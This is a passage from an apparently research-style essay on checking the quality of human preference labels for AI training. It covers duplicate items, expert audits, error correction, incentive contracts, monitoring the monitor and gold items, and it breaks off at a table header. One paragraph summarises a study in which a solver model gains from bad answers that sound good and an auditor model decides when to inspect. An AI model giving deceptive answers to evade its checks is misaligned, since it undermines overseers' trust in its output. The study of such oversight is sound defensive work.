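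Reducing clarity from 0.9 to 0.3 shrinks the gap between the two raters to a third of its size, which alone would multiply the number of audits needed by nine. The actual increase is 21-fold because agreement rates near 50% also vary more from sample to sample than rates near 90%.

The middle row is probably the most realistic. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two annotators who judged the same contest picked the same answer 72.1% of the time, which corresponds to a clarity of about 0.44 if all annotators were fully attentive. The average rater in the 100,000-label project produced 200 labels. Even the first row would require two thirds of them, and the other two rows would require far more than 200.

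A test that gives more weight to the clear items, for instance, could do better than counting agreements. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a floor on the error of every possible test, including one that uses the exact share of careful people who would prefer each answer. The chance of passing a careless rater and the chance of failing a careful one add up to at least ½e^(−*nD*), where *n* is the number of labels inspected and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two raters' labels are distributed. Suppose one rater is at 80% attention and the other at 100%. If three quarters of careful people prefer the same answer on every item, *D* is 0.0064, and the floor stays above 10% until the auditor has inspected 251 labels. If 95% of them prefer the same answer, 28 labels are enough to bring the floor down to 10%.

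The researchers calculated this floor for four public preference datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it took 100 to 500 inspected labels to bring the combined error down to a reasonable level. On Skywork, where most preferences are clear, it took far fewer. If a rater produced 1,000 labels a week and was checked weekly, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them each week, which the researchers consider infeasible for every rater. They add that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

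The exact numbers are uncertain because the preference probabilities came from reward models, GPT-4 scores and average attribute ratings, not from many people judging the same pair. A model's confidence may poorly predict how people would split. But real tests will need more labels than the minimum, because no auditor knows the true probabilities. The case against using deep audits to grade individual raters is therefore even stronger than it would be if every item had a right answer.

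### Duplicate items

Liu and colleagues' alternative is to show the rater some items twice. A coin-flipper gives the same label twice half the time. A careful rater does so with probability 1 − *δ*/2, where *δ* measures the rater's own inconsistency. It is as if the careful rater made a fresh guess on a share *δ* of the repeats. The overall rate of self-agreement is

*a*(1 − *δ*/2) + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*(1 − *δ*))/2.

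This is the earlier formula with 1 − *δ* in place of clarity, so the developer learns more about attention from a duplicate than from an expert check whenever 1 − *δ* is greater than *c*. For both methods, the smallest achievable error in an estimate of *a* shrinks with the square root of the number of checks and grows as the factor (1 − *δ* for duplicates, *c* for expert checks) falls. Halving the factor requires about four times as many checks for the same precision.

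With *δ* = 0.02, the value in the paper's main payment calculations, 82 duplicates would distinguish the 80% rater from the 95% rater. At two minutes each, they take less than three hours of the rater's time. In the paper's simulations, duplicates often beat even the theoretical floor for expert checks, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many comparisons are close. They can do so because the second label adds information that the original dataset does not contain.

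The advantage of duplicates over audits depends on why people disagree. Two people with different but settled tastes often disagree with each other and rarely with themselves, so duplicates work well. If instead each person's choice is a fresh draw with probability *p*, a rater agrees with their own earlier label no more often than with a like-minded expert's. Then 1 − *δ* equals *c*, and a duplicate is no more informative than an audit.

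Recent evidence suggests that people's tastes are less settled than Liu and colleagues assume. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If all ten had been fully attentive, 68% would imply a *δ* of 0.64, while the highest value Liu and colleagues tried in their sensitivity check was 0.20.

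The study is small, and it exaggerates *δ* by counting a participant who moved from a preference to a tie as inconsistent. Other kinds of judgement may be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pairs much later in reversed order. Still, a developer should measure *δ* before relying on duplicates. At *δ* = 0.64, telling the two raters apart would take about 1,900 duplicates, or about 64 hours of rating. That is far less than the expert hours in the middle row of the table, but almost ten times the average rater's total output.

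The formula also applies only if the rater is careful both times they label an item or neither time. If attention varies independently between the two labels, both are careful with probability *a*², and self-agreement is (1 + *a*²(1 − *δ*))/2. A rater with 80% attention and perfectly stable tastes would then match their own labels 82% of the time, and a developer using the original formula would estimate the rater's attention at 64%.

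Raters who have no opinion on an item can also look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found a participant in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A developer who wants to measure how attentive raters are should therefore repeat items on which most people would have a clear opinion.

### Mistakes that a rater repeats

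*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (one annotator gives the same answer again), reproducibility (different annotators give the same answer) and accuracy (the answers match a standard). Giving an annotator the same item twice measures only stability, so it can't detect an annotator who misreads an instruction the same way every time.

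Choosing the longer answer is the obvious example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always doing so reproduces 57.1% of human labels from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers, and 57.7% of those from PRISM. If the auditor's choices favour length about as much as those labels do, a rater who always chose the longer answer would agree with the auditor about 57% of the time. At a clarity of 0.44, this rater's attention would be about 32% under the agreement formula, so a deep audit would reveal the problem that the duplicates did not reveal.

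The developer can detect this shortcut without either check by counting how often each rater picks the longer answer. A rater who always picks the answer on the left is also easy to catch if the repeat swaps the two answers, because every label will flip. Expert judgement matters for shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for.

Some raters also get their labels from a language model. If the model usually gives the same answer to the same question, these raters look consistent, and two who use the same model will also agree with each other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score based on how strongly raters' answers correlate after accounting for labels that the developer generates with language models. Agreement that comes only from copying a model then no longer counts in a rater's favour. The method detected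 low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets, but it needs model labels that resemble the ones the raters copied.

Errors that careful raters share can make clarity negative. Suppose that on a tenth of the items one answer contains an invented statistic, and only 30% of careful raters pick the sound answer, while 90% of auditors do. Clarity on these items is (−0.4)(0.8) = −0.32, so a fully attentive rater agrees with the auditor 34% of the time, less often than someone flipping a coin, who would agree 50% of the time. If clarity on the remaining items is 0.64, the overall average is 0.54. An auditor who assumed that clarity was 0.64 on every item would wrongly conclude that raters had flipped a coin on 15% of the items, even though the raters were fully attentive. The developer might then pay for more effort, which would make the labels on the affected items worse.

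*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also warns against judging labels by agreement alone. It draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and traces annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity.

### Correcting for the auditor's errors

Some items do have a checkable answer, such as whether a quotation is real or a program runs. An error rate makes sense for these, but the auditor will sometimes be wrong. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and they often apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

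Let *s* be the share of wrong labels that the auditor rejects (the sensitivity) and *t* the share of right labels that the auditor accepts (the specificity). If the true error rate is *e*, the auditor will reject a share

*d* = *se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*)

of the labels. The first term covers wrong labels that the auditor catches, and the second covers right labels that the auditor rejects by mistake. Solving for *e* gives the correction:

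*e* = (*d* + *t* − 1)/(*s* + *t* − 1).

Suppose an auditor rejects 13.5% of 865 labels, and is known to catch 90% of wrong labels and to accept 95% of right ones. The corrected error rate is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10%. One third of the rejected labels were right, because 90% of all the labels were right and the auditor rejected 5% of those. If the developer replaced every audited label with the auditor's choice, the error rate in the audited sample would fall from 10% to 5.5%.

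The correction also widens the margin, from 2 points with a perfect auditor to 2.7 with this one, because the formula divides the sampling error by 0.85 as well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/(*s* + *t* − 1)². If an auditor rejects right and wrong labels equally often, *s* + *t* − 1 is zero, and the audits provide no information about the error rate, however many are done.

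In practice the developer has to estimate *s* and *t* too. If those estimates came from 50 labels known to be wrong and 100 known to be right, the margin would grow to about 5.3 points. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from *t*. When errors are rare, most labels are right, so slightly misjudging how often the auditor rejects right labels changes the result a lot. Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a survey, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 points, larger than the figure itself.

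The same correction works for an AI auditor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction barely changes a raw rate of 20% but lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%. It therefore matters most for datasets with few errors.

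The formula can give an impossible answer. If the auditor in the example rejected only 3% of labels, the corrected error rate would be −2.4%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the assumed accuracy is wrong for these items. An auditor tested on short factual answers may do much worse on long legal ones. A very low rejection rate is especially suspect because the auditor may be missing errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a customer-facing system. If such a judge finds no failures, that result does not limit how high the true failure rate could be until people have independently measured how much the judge misses.

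### Double audits

In a double audit, two experts judge the same item without seeing each other's verdict or the rater's choice. If they disagree, a third expert adjudicates, usually after reading both sets of reasons. Suppose each expert is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the others. The first two will disagree on 9.5% of items and both be wrong on 0.25%. If the adjudicator is also wrong 5% of the time, the final verdict is wrong on about 0.7% of items, compared with 5% for a single expert. The process takes about 2.1 audits per item.

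This arithmetic assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 2 of the 5 percentage points are errors that every expert would make, perhaps because they all trust the same outdated reference book. The final error rate is then about 2.3%, and adjudication can't remove the shared errors because the experts agree on those items. The experts will also disagree on only about 6% of items, so the developer would estimate each expert's error rate at about 3% instead of 5%. *JudgmentBench* warns that people can agree closely because they respond to the same surface cues. Two experts with different training and sources are therefore more useful in a double audit than two close colleagues.

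Repeating every audit is rarely worth the money. Repeating a random subset is enough to measure the auditors' accuracy, and the adjudicated verdicts can be used to estimate *s* and *t*. In the 865-label audit, repeating 200 checks would take 150 hours, plus about 14 for adjudication. About 20 of the 200 labels would be wrong, so the estimate of *s* would be rough. The estimate of *t*, which is more important, would use the other 180 or so labels.

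The adjudicator should also be able to record that neither answer is better. If the adjudicator had to pick a winner between two answers about the history of the bed, a difference of taste would count as an error by either the rater or one of the experts.

The developer can estimate clarity on contested items from how often auditors agree with each other. Suppose two auditors agree on 82% of items, and raters agree with an auditor on 74%. If careful raters have the same leanings as auditors, clarity is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, and the raters' average attentive share is (2 × 0.74 − 1)/0.64 = 75%. With 865 audits, the margin of error on that share is about 9 points, even if the clarity estimate is exact.

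The same two agreement rates can also arise when no rater chooses at random. Suppose auditors, with 45 minutes, pick the better answer 90% of the time, and fully attentive raters, with two minutes, pick it 80% of the time. The auditors will then agree with each other on 82% of items and with the raters on 74%.

Duplicates can help separate the two cases. If the raters also match their own earlier labels 95% of the time, the duplicate formula gives an attentive share of 90% or more, so coin-flipping can't explain the gap. The raters may have lacked time or followed a stable shortcut, and the developer will have to look at the adjudicators' reasons to find out which.

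## Incentive theory: how often checks must come to deter careless rating

An audit that only estimates an error rate can stop at several hundred checks, however large the dataset. Deterring careless rating takes more checks as the dataset grows, because a rater's decision to judge an item carefully depends on the chance that someone will check it. A developer who doubles the number of labels has to double the number of audits to keep that chance the same.

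### The basic condition

Suppose that flipping a coin instead of judging an item saves a rater effort worth *g*. The auditor checks each item with probability *π*, and the rater loses an amount *L* if the auditor disagrees with the label. Carelessness does not pay, on average, if

*π* × (added chance of a failed check) × *L* ≥ *g*.

Under the attentive-share model, a careful judgement fails a check with probability (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is clarity, and a coin flip fails with probability ½. Carelessness therefore raises the chance of failing a check by *c*/2, so deterring it requires an audit rate of at least 2*g*/(*cL*).

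For example, a rater who earns $20 an hour saves about $0.50 worth of time per item by spending half a minute on a careless judgement instead of two minutes on a careful one. If the developer pays a $20 bonus for each audited label that matches the auditor's choice, a failed check costs the rater $20.

| Clarity | Audit rate needed | Chance that a careful label fails its audit | Failed audits in 200 labels, careful rater / coin-flipper | Expert hours for 100,000 labels |
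|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 5% | 0.6 / 5.6 | about 4,170 |
| 0.44 | 11.4% | 28% | 6.4 / 11.4 | about 8,520 |
| 0.3 | 16.7% | 35% | 11.7 / 16.7 | 12,500 |

The two failure counts in each row differ by five because five lost bonuses cancel the $100 of effort that a careless rater saves on 200 items. A careful rater will rarely lose a bonus at clarity 0.9. At 0.3 the incentive is just as strong in theory, but a careful rater still fails more than a third of the audits and may reasonably conclude that the bonus depends on luck.

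Expert time is the bigger obstacle. Even the audits in the first row take more expert hours than the 3,300 hours of rating they are meant to protect.

A single audit rate also deters carelessness least on the hardest comparisons. If a difficult comparison takes five minutes, guessing might save the rater $1.50, and such items tend to have low clarity. At clarity 0.3, the audit rate would have to be 50% to deter guessing. A rater facing a uniform rate of 16.7% would do best to judge the easy items properly and guess on the hard ones, where the developer probably most wanted human judgment.

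### Rare checks with severe penalties

The condition depends only on the product of *π* and *L*, so raising the stakes would save expert time. At clarity 0.9, a $200 bonus would need an audit rate of 0.56%, or about 420 hours. A $2,000 bonus would need 56 audits for the whole dataset, and most of the 500 raters would never have a label audited.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, looks for the law enforcement policy that minimizes the sum of the harm from offences and the costs of catching and punishing offenders. If people respond only to the average penalty, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. The sum is therefore smallest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is very large.

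The first obstacle is that people can lose only what they have. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the best fine for risk-neutral people equals their entire wealth. A developer can take much less, seldom more than a rater's pay for the current batch. In the example, a rater earns about $133 for 200 labels.

Suppose the developer drops the bonuses and announces that a single failed audit forfeits the whole $133. If every item had a clear answer, an audit rate of 1.4% would deter guessing, because a rater who guessed throughout would have only a one in four chance of getting paid. At clarity 0.9, no audit rate is enough, because a low rate lets too many careless raters get paid and a high rate makes most careful raters forfeit the money too. The best compromise is a rate of about 2.6%, at which a careful rater keeps the money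 77% of the time and a careless one 8% of the time. That difference is worth about $93, less than the $100 of effort that guessing saves. At clarity 0.44, the largest possible difference is worth $28.

Wrongful penalties treat some raters unfairly and also weaken deterrence, because a rater who expects to be penalized anyway has less reason to work carefully. Separate small bonuses avoid this problem, since a rater who fails one audit can still earn the next bonus.

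In Becker's model, risk aversion makes rare, severe penalties more attractive, because someone who dislikes risk fears a small chance of a large fine more than its average cost would suggest. But *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), a later survey by Polinsky and Shavell, explains that risk aversion can also make a smaller fine better, because bearing risk is itself a burden. In rating, careful workers bear that risk too. With $20 bonuses at clarity 0.9, a careful rater earns about $211 in bonuses on 200 labels, give or take $63. With $2,000 bonuses the average is the same, but nine in ten careful raters get nothing. Few people would accept that without higher base pay, which reduces the savings on audits.

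People may also be unwilling to carry out a severe penalty. Becker notes that judges or juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh. A manager might similarly hesitate to dismiss a rater over one disagreement about a close call, especially knowing that careful raters fail 28% of such checks. Once raters notice this hesitation, they will expect to lose much less from failing a check than the announced penalty.

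### Spot checks or agreement with other raters

When expert time is expensive, the developer could pay raters for agreeing with each other and use experts only for occasional spot checks. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares this combination with spot checks alone. Its main example is a large class in which students grade each other's essays and a teaching assistant re-grades a random few.

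In one model, each grader can either make an effort to learn something useful about an essay's quality or effortlessly observe a cue such as its length or formatting. With some probability, the grader's report is compared with that of a trusted evaluator, who is unbiased but can make mistakes. Otherwise, the grader receives either a constant payment or a reward based on agreement with other graders.

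For spot checks with a constant payment, the minimum check rate is the cost of effort divided by the extra reward that effort earns when a check occurs. This is the condition above, except that the comparison is with the best effortless strategy, which need not be a coin flip. If the longer answer matches the auditor's choice 57% of the time, as it matches human labels in some public datasets, picking it every time beats guessing. At clarity 0.44 a careful rater matches the auditor 72% of the time, so care adds 15 percentage points instead of 22, and the required audit rate rises from 11.4% to 16.7%. If a free chatbot matched the auditor as often as a careful rater did, no audit rate would deter copying from it. (Whether the developer should then be paying people for those labels is another matter.)

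Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other can keep them careful without any audits if the other raters are all careful. Suppose clarity is 0.9, and the developer keeps the $20 bonus for matching the auditor and adds $2 on each unaudited item for matching another rater. A careful rater then matches the others 95% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. The difference is worth $0.90, more than the $0.50 of effort.

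The trouble is that raters can also agree without reading anything. Suppose they all pick the longer answer, and to keep the numbers simple, suppose length has nothing to do with quality. They now match each other every time. One rater who starts judging carefully will match the rest only half the time, which costs about $1 per unaudited item on top of the effort. To make careful judgement worthwhile for that one rater, the audit rate has to satisfy

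9*π* ≥ 0.5 + (1 − *π*),

where 9*π* is the gain from matching the auditor more often. The answer is 15%, compared with 5.6% if the developer pays no reward for agreement.

Gao and colleagues set a weaker condition, that all raters be better off when everyone is careful than when everyone follows the cue. Meeting it in the example takes an audit rate of 6.6%, still more than 5.6%. The result holds for any scheme in which following the cue would be stable, and would pay everyone at least as well as honest effort, if effort were free and nobody checked. They show that, under natural conditions on the cue and the checks, this covers every scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how raters' opinions are distributed.

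Some of those schemes improve on the one in the example by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, so raters who always pick the answer on the left earn nothing. Raters can still earn money without judging quality if they all follow a cue that varies from item to item, such as length. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme that uses only the raters' reports cannot guarantee that honest effort pays best, because it can't distinguish reports based on quality from reports based on some other feature that everyone can see.

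I would not read the theorem as a ban on peer rewards, though, and a developer has two reasons to be cautious about it.

The model treats rewards as free, which suits marks or points better than wages. Raters who never meet may not all settle on the same cue, although length is an easy choice. Spot checks alone have the practical advantage that a rater's best choice doesn't depend on what the other raters do.

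A developer can also save expert time by letting the audit rate depend on the label. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies graders who give one of two grades and earn a reward only when a check confirms their report. The best scheme of this kind checks each grader at a rate that depends only on their own report.

For the length problem, this means auditing a label more often when it favours the shorter answer. Suppose careful raters and auditors each pick the longer answer 57% of the time and agree on 72% of items. If the auditor checks 10.2% of labels that favour the longer answer and 13.6% of the others, raters who put in no effort do equally badly whether they always pick the longer answer or always pick the shorter one. The auditor then checks 11.7% of labels overall instead of 16.7%. Because the rates are known, inverse-propensity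 weighting still gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

### A pass mark or a sliding scale

Developers often judge a rater on a batch of checks and pay a bonus if enough of them pass. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare this pass-or-fail contract with a linear one, in which pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. In their model, the rater chooses what share of the work to do attentively, finds extra attention increasingly tiring, and dislikes risk. The shortfall of a contract based on *n* checks is how much less the developer gains than it would if it could observe attention directly and pay a fixed wage for the right amount.

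The shortfall of a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks more slowly with extra checks than one might expect, because raters adjust their behaviour. If they didn't, the chance of failing a good rater by bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, *n*. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a rater who is almost certain to pass can save effort at very little risk, and so reduces effort until their work is closer to the pass mark.

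For example, suppose clarity is 0.9 and the pass mark is 86%, the average result of a rater with 80% attention. The bonus for passing is $200. The rater values the effort of full attention at $100, and the effort of partial attention proportionally less. With 100 checks, the rater's best choice is about 94% attention, which leaves a margin for bad luck. The best choice falls to 86% with 1,000 checks and 82% with 10,000, because more accurate measurement lets the rater leave a smaller margin.

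The developer can raise the mark to compensate, but the raters it wants will then sit just above it, and some will still miss the bonus through bad luck. The proof in *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the reward for a little more attention follows a bell curve centred near the pass mark, with a width of about 1/√*n*. A rater stops adding effort where this curve falls below the cost of extra effort, roughly √(log *n*/*n*) above the mark. The chance of missing the bonus there is of order 1/√(*n* log *n*). The shortfall is of the same order, because a rater who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept that chance.

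Linear pay has no pass mark. Its risk comes from the variance of an average of *n* checks, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/*n*. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 divides the shortfall by 10 under linear pay, but by only about 3.9 under a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can beat the 1/*n* rate, though another contract might reduce the shortfall by a constant factor.

Vague items also increase the number of checks needed. Both shortfalls depend on *n* multiplied by *c*²/(1 − *c*²*a*²), which measures how much one check reveals about the attentive share *a*. At 95% attention, matching linear pay's shortfall at clarity 0.9 takes about 13 times as many checks at clarity 0.44 and 31 times as many at 0.3.

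These results describe what happens as *n* grows large, but *n* stays small in deep audits. At an audit rate of 5.6%, a rater with 200 labels has about 11 of them checked. The formulas do not show which contract is better with 11 checks, although linear pay seems the safer default because one unlucky check lowers the rater's pay only slightly.

The case for linear pay also depends on raters adjusting their attention smoothly. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues build on found that when people choose among a few distinct levels of effort, pass-or-fail bonuses are the better contract and their shortfall does vanish exponentially. This may better describe a rater deciding whether to do the work or paste it into a chatbot. If raters are indifferent to risk and the developer can set any payments it likes, linear pay reaches the ideal with a single check, so the shortfall comes entirely from raters'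 aversion to risk.

Liu and colleagues favour basing pay on duplicate items. This is risky because a rater who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus for consistency. Bonuses tied to duplicates also need at least a few expert checks.

### Who keeps the auditor honest

Everything so far assumes an auditor who does the job properly. Auditors also get tired, and a successful scheme gives them less to find.

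*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with two models in place of two people. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to inspect the answers. The solver gains *Ω* from giving a bad answer that sounds good, and loses *D* if the auditor catches it. The auditor gains *R* for catching a bad answer, loses *k* on each inspection, and loses a further *F* if the inspected answer was good.

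No steady behaviour is stable in this game. If the solver always behaves, inspections only cost the auditor money, so the auditor stops. Once the auditor stops, bad answers pay, and once bad answers are common, inspections pay again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with

share of good answers = (*R* − *k*)/(*R* + *F*), and audit rate = *Ω*/*D*.

With *R* = 10, *k* = 1, *F* = 0, *Ω* = 1 and *D* = 20, the solver gives good answers 90% of the time and the auditor inspects 5% of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty *D* to 40 halves the audit rate to 2.5%, because a larger penalty deters bad answers with fewer audits, but it leaves the share of good answers at 90%. Doubling the auditor's reward *R* to 20 raises that share to 95%.

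Models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards as training proceeded. They tested this on a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write one test meant to break the program. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked so far. With these adaptive rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29%. They stayed at around 60% under fixed rewards or when the solver trained alone. Each method had only one training run, and some of the drop came from the solver declining more often. On a separate coding benchmark, the adaptive method gave fewer wrong programs than one of the fixed-reward methods (57% against 84%) but also solved fewer problems.

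A developer who audits human labels can escape the cycle by having a computer draw items at a fixed rate and requiring the auditor to judge each one, even after months of clean results. The developer may still be tempted to cut the audit from the budget if auditors keep finding no errors. The auditor also still decides how carefully to check each item. If 90% of labels are right, an auditor who approves everything after a glance will be right 90% of the time.

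Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract for this situation. The 2010 working version explains it with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check each night whether the till matches the bills. A flat wage gives Bob no reason to count the money. If Ann instead pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can earn it by making that report without counting. So Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. Airport security uses the same method when it superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens.

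For a label audit, the developer would plant some items whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose a proper audit costs the auditor $45 of effort per item, and that 5% of the items carry a planted wrong label and another 5% a planted right one. An auditor who approves everything gets half of the planted items right. If a careful auditor gets all of them right, the developer has to pay $900 for each correct verdict on a planted item to make the effort worthwhile. If only 1% of items are planted wrong and 1% planted right, the payment rises to $4,500. Rahman acknowledges that the payments grow without limit as the tests become rarer, the same problem that limits severe penalties for raters. The planted errors must also look like real ones, or the auditor will check carefully only the items that look planted.

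Double audits, in which two auditors check the same label, measure how accurate auditors are, but they don't ensure that auditors work carefully. If the developer pays the two auditors for agreeing with each other, both can approve everything and agree perfectly.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Rahman's scheme fails if the person who knows about the missing money tells Bob. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of self-interested monitors, each watching the next, in which neighbours can make private deals to avoid punishment. Monitoring is then impossible, however long the chain, unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. A developer can make such deals difficult by hiding raters' identities from auditors and assigning items at random. These measures help less when one company supplies both the raters and the auditors, because the company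 benefits from a clean report.

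## Gold-standard items: construction, tests and limits

Gold items make frequent checks affordable because the developer pays for an expert judgement once and reuses it with many raters. In the 100,000-label project, deterring guesswork with $20 bonuses took about 4,170 hours of deep audits at clarity 0.9. If the checks are gold items whose answers are certain, clarity is 1 and the required rate falls to 5%, so the developer mixes ten or eleven gold items into each rater's 200 ordinary ones. Two experts could each judge the same 100 candidate items in a total of 150 hours. About 53 raters would then see each item, and the raters would spend about 175 hours on gold items in total.

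Gold items save time only because they are reused. If every check needed a new one, even a single expert would spend about 3,900 hours preparing them, nearly as long as the audits would take.

### How developers build and use gold items

Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes how to create gold items on a commercial labelling platform. The developer loads the project's data and picks some items as test questions, so gold items come from the same source as ordinary work.

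Other developers find candidates in a pilot round. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators matched quotations about vaccination with labels, and the researchers chose four test questions from pairs that had very high agreement in an earlier round. One pair matched the label "Family & Friends" with a quotation from a speaker who had encouraged their sons and daughter to vaccinate their own children. High agreement is a convenient filter, but raters can agree on a mistake. For preference labels, it is safer to have two experts judge each candidate separately, with as much time as a deep audit allows, and to drop any item on which they differ.

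On Appen's platform, the developer enters the correct answer and a reason for it. They can accept more than one answer, or grade only one of several questions about an item, which helps when part of the item is a matter of taste.

New raters usually start with a quiz of gold items. The developer sets the number of questions and the pass mark. With ten two-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%, someone flipping a coin passes 17% of the time. Raising the mark to 90% cuts the coin-flipper's chance to 1%, while a rater who gets 95% of such questions right still passes 91% of the time. But a quiz only shows how raters perform when they know they are being tested.

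Raters who pass move on to ordinary work, where the platform inserts more gold items at a rate the developer chooses. By default, a rater who answers one sees the correct answer and the reason for it, so the item also serves as training. The developer can turn this feedback off for each item with a setting called "Hide Answer", so that raters don't learn the item was a test. A reasonable compromise between training raters and concealing the tests is to give feedback during the quiz and hide the answers during work.

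Raters can also contest a gold item they think is unfair. Appen shows developers how often raters missed and contested each item, and advises them to look for a fault in the item when either number is high. If the developer corrects or disables a bad item, the platform recalculates the scores of everyone who answered it, and raters whom it had wrongly excluded can return. For preference labels, contested gold items are good candidates for expert review, because an error in the answer key repeatedly penalizes careful raters.

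Finally, the developer can remove raters whose accuracy falls below the threshold and discard their labels, but this can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality. They still had to pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students in a pilot cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

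Ten or eleven gold items are enough to identify a rater who guesses on every item, but not one who is careless some of the time. A rater with 80% attention has a 35% chance of answering all ten of ten gold items correctly, and a rater with 95% attention has a 78% chance. Telling these two raters apart takes about 70 gold items under the error limits used earlier for deep audits. That is about half the number of deep audits needed at clarity 0.9, and raters rather than experts do the extra work.

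### What makes a good gold item

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold items from their model of how raters respond to bonuses. A gold item should have a nearly certain answer and the same form as ordinary items.

The first criterion requires clarity close to 1, so that a wrong answer suggests a lack of effort. Gold items should be similar in form to other items because the developer assumes that raters behave the same way on both. If raters can tell which items are gold, they can save their effort for those.

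Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find suitable items in a large dataset. The model estimates the probability *p* that people will prefer the first answer, and the method selects the items with the largest |*p* − ½|. They suggest using a few tens to about a hundred items and recommend having experts check the model's shortlist.

They tested the idea on six preference datasets by comparing a public reward model's choices with the existing labels. On most of the datasets, the model matched over 90% of the labels for the 10% of items where it was most confident. Two smaller reward models showed a similar pattern. However, the datasets were somewhat favourable to the method. The labels in one came from GPT-4 rather than from people. The researchers left ties out of another dataset, and from a third they left out pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

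Accuracy just above 90% isn't good enough for an answer key. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a perfect rater will score 92% and look like someone who pays attention to 84% of the items and guesses on the rest. The expert check is therefore important, and it is affordable because the experts only read the shortlist.

Selecting gold items by a reward model's confidence can also introduce the model's biases into the gold set. Suppose the model is most confident when the better answer is much longer, so that the longer answer is correct in 80% of the gold items. A rater who always picks the longer answer will score 80%, even though that habit matches only about 57% of labels in some public datasets. Developers can prevent this by balancing the set so that the longer answer is correct half the time, and by balancing position and confident tone in the same way.

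### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues tested their criteria with 90 paid participants recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to prompts about harmful or sensitive subjects, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold items. Participants knew there was an attention check resembling the other questions, and they earned a bonus of half their base pay if they got both gold items right.

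For 45 participants, the gold items were two ordinary pairs with very clear answers. A reward model trained on the dataset gave the preferred response in each pair a probability above 99.99%, which corresponds to a score gap of more than 9. The other 45 participants saw the same pairs with an added sentence identifying the question as an attention check and specifying which response to select. Surveys often use such instructed items, whose correct answer is certain but which look different from the rest of the work.

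The outcome was accuracy on the other seven pairs, measured against the dataset's own labels. These pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers had chosen pairs on which a reward model gave the labelled answer a probability above 90%.

| Kind of gold item | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of raters who missed at least one | Gap |
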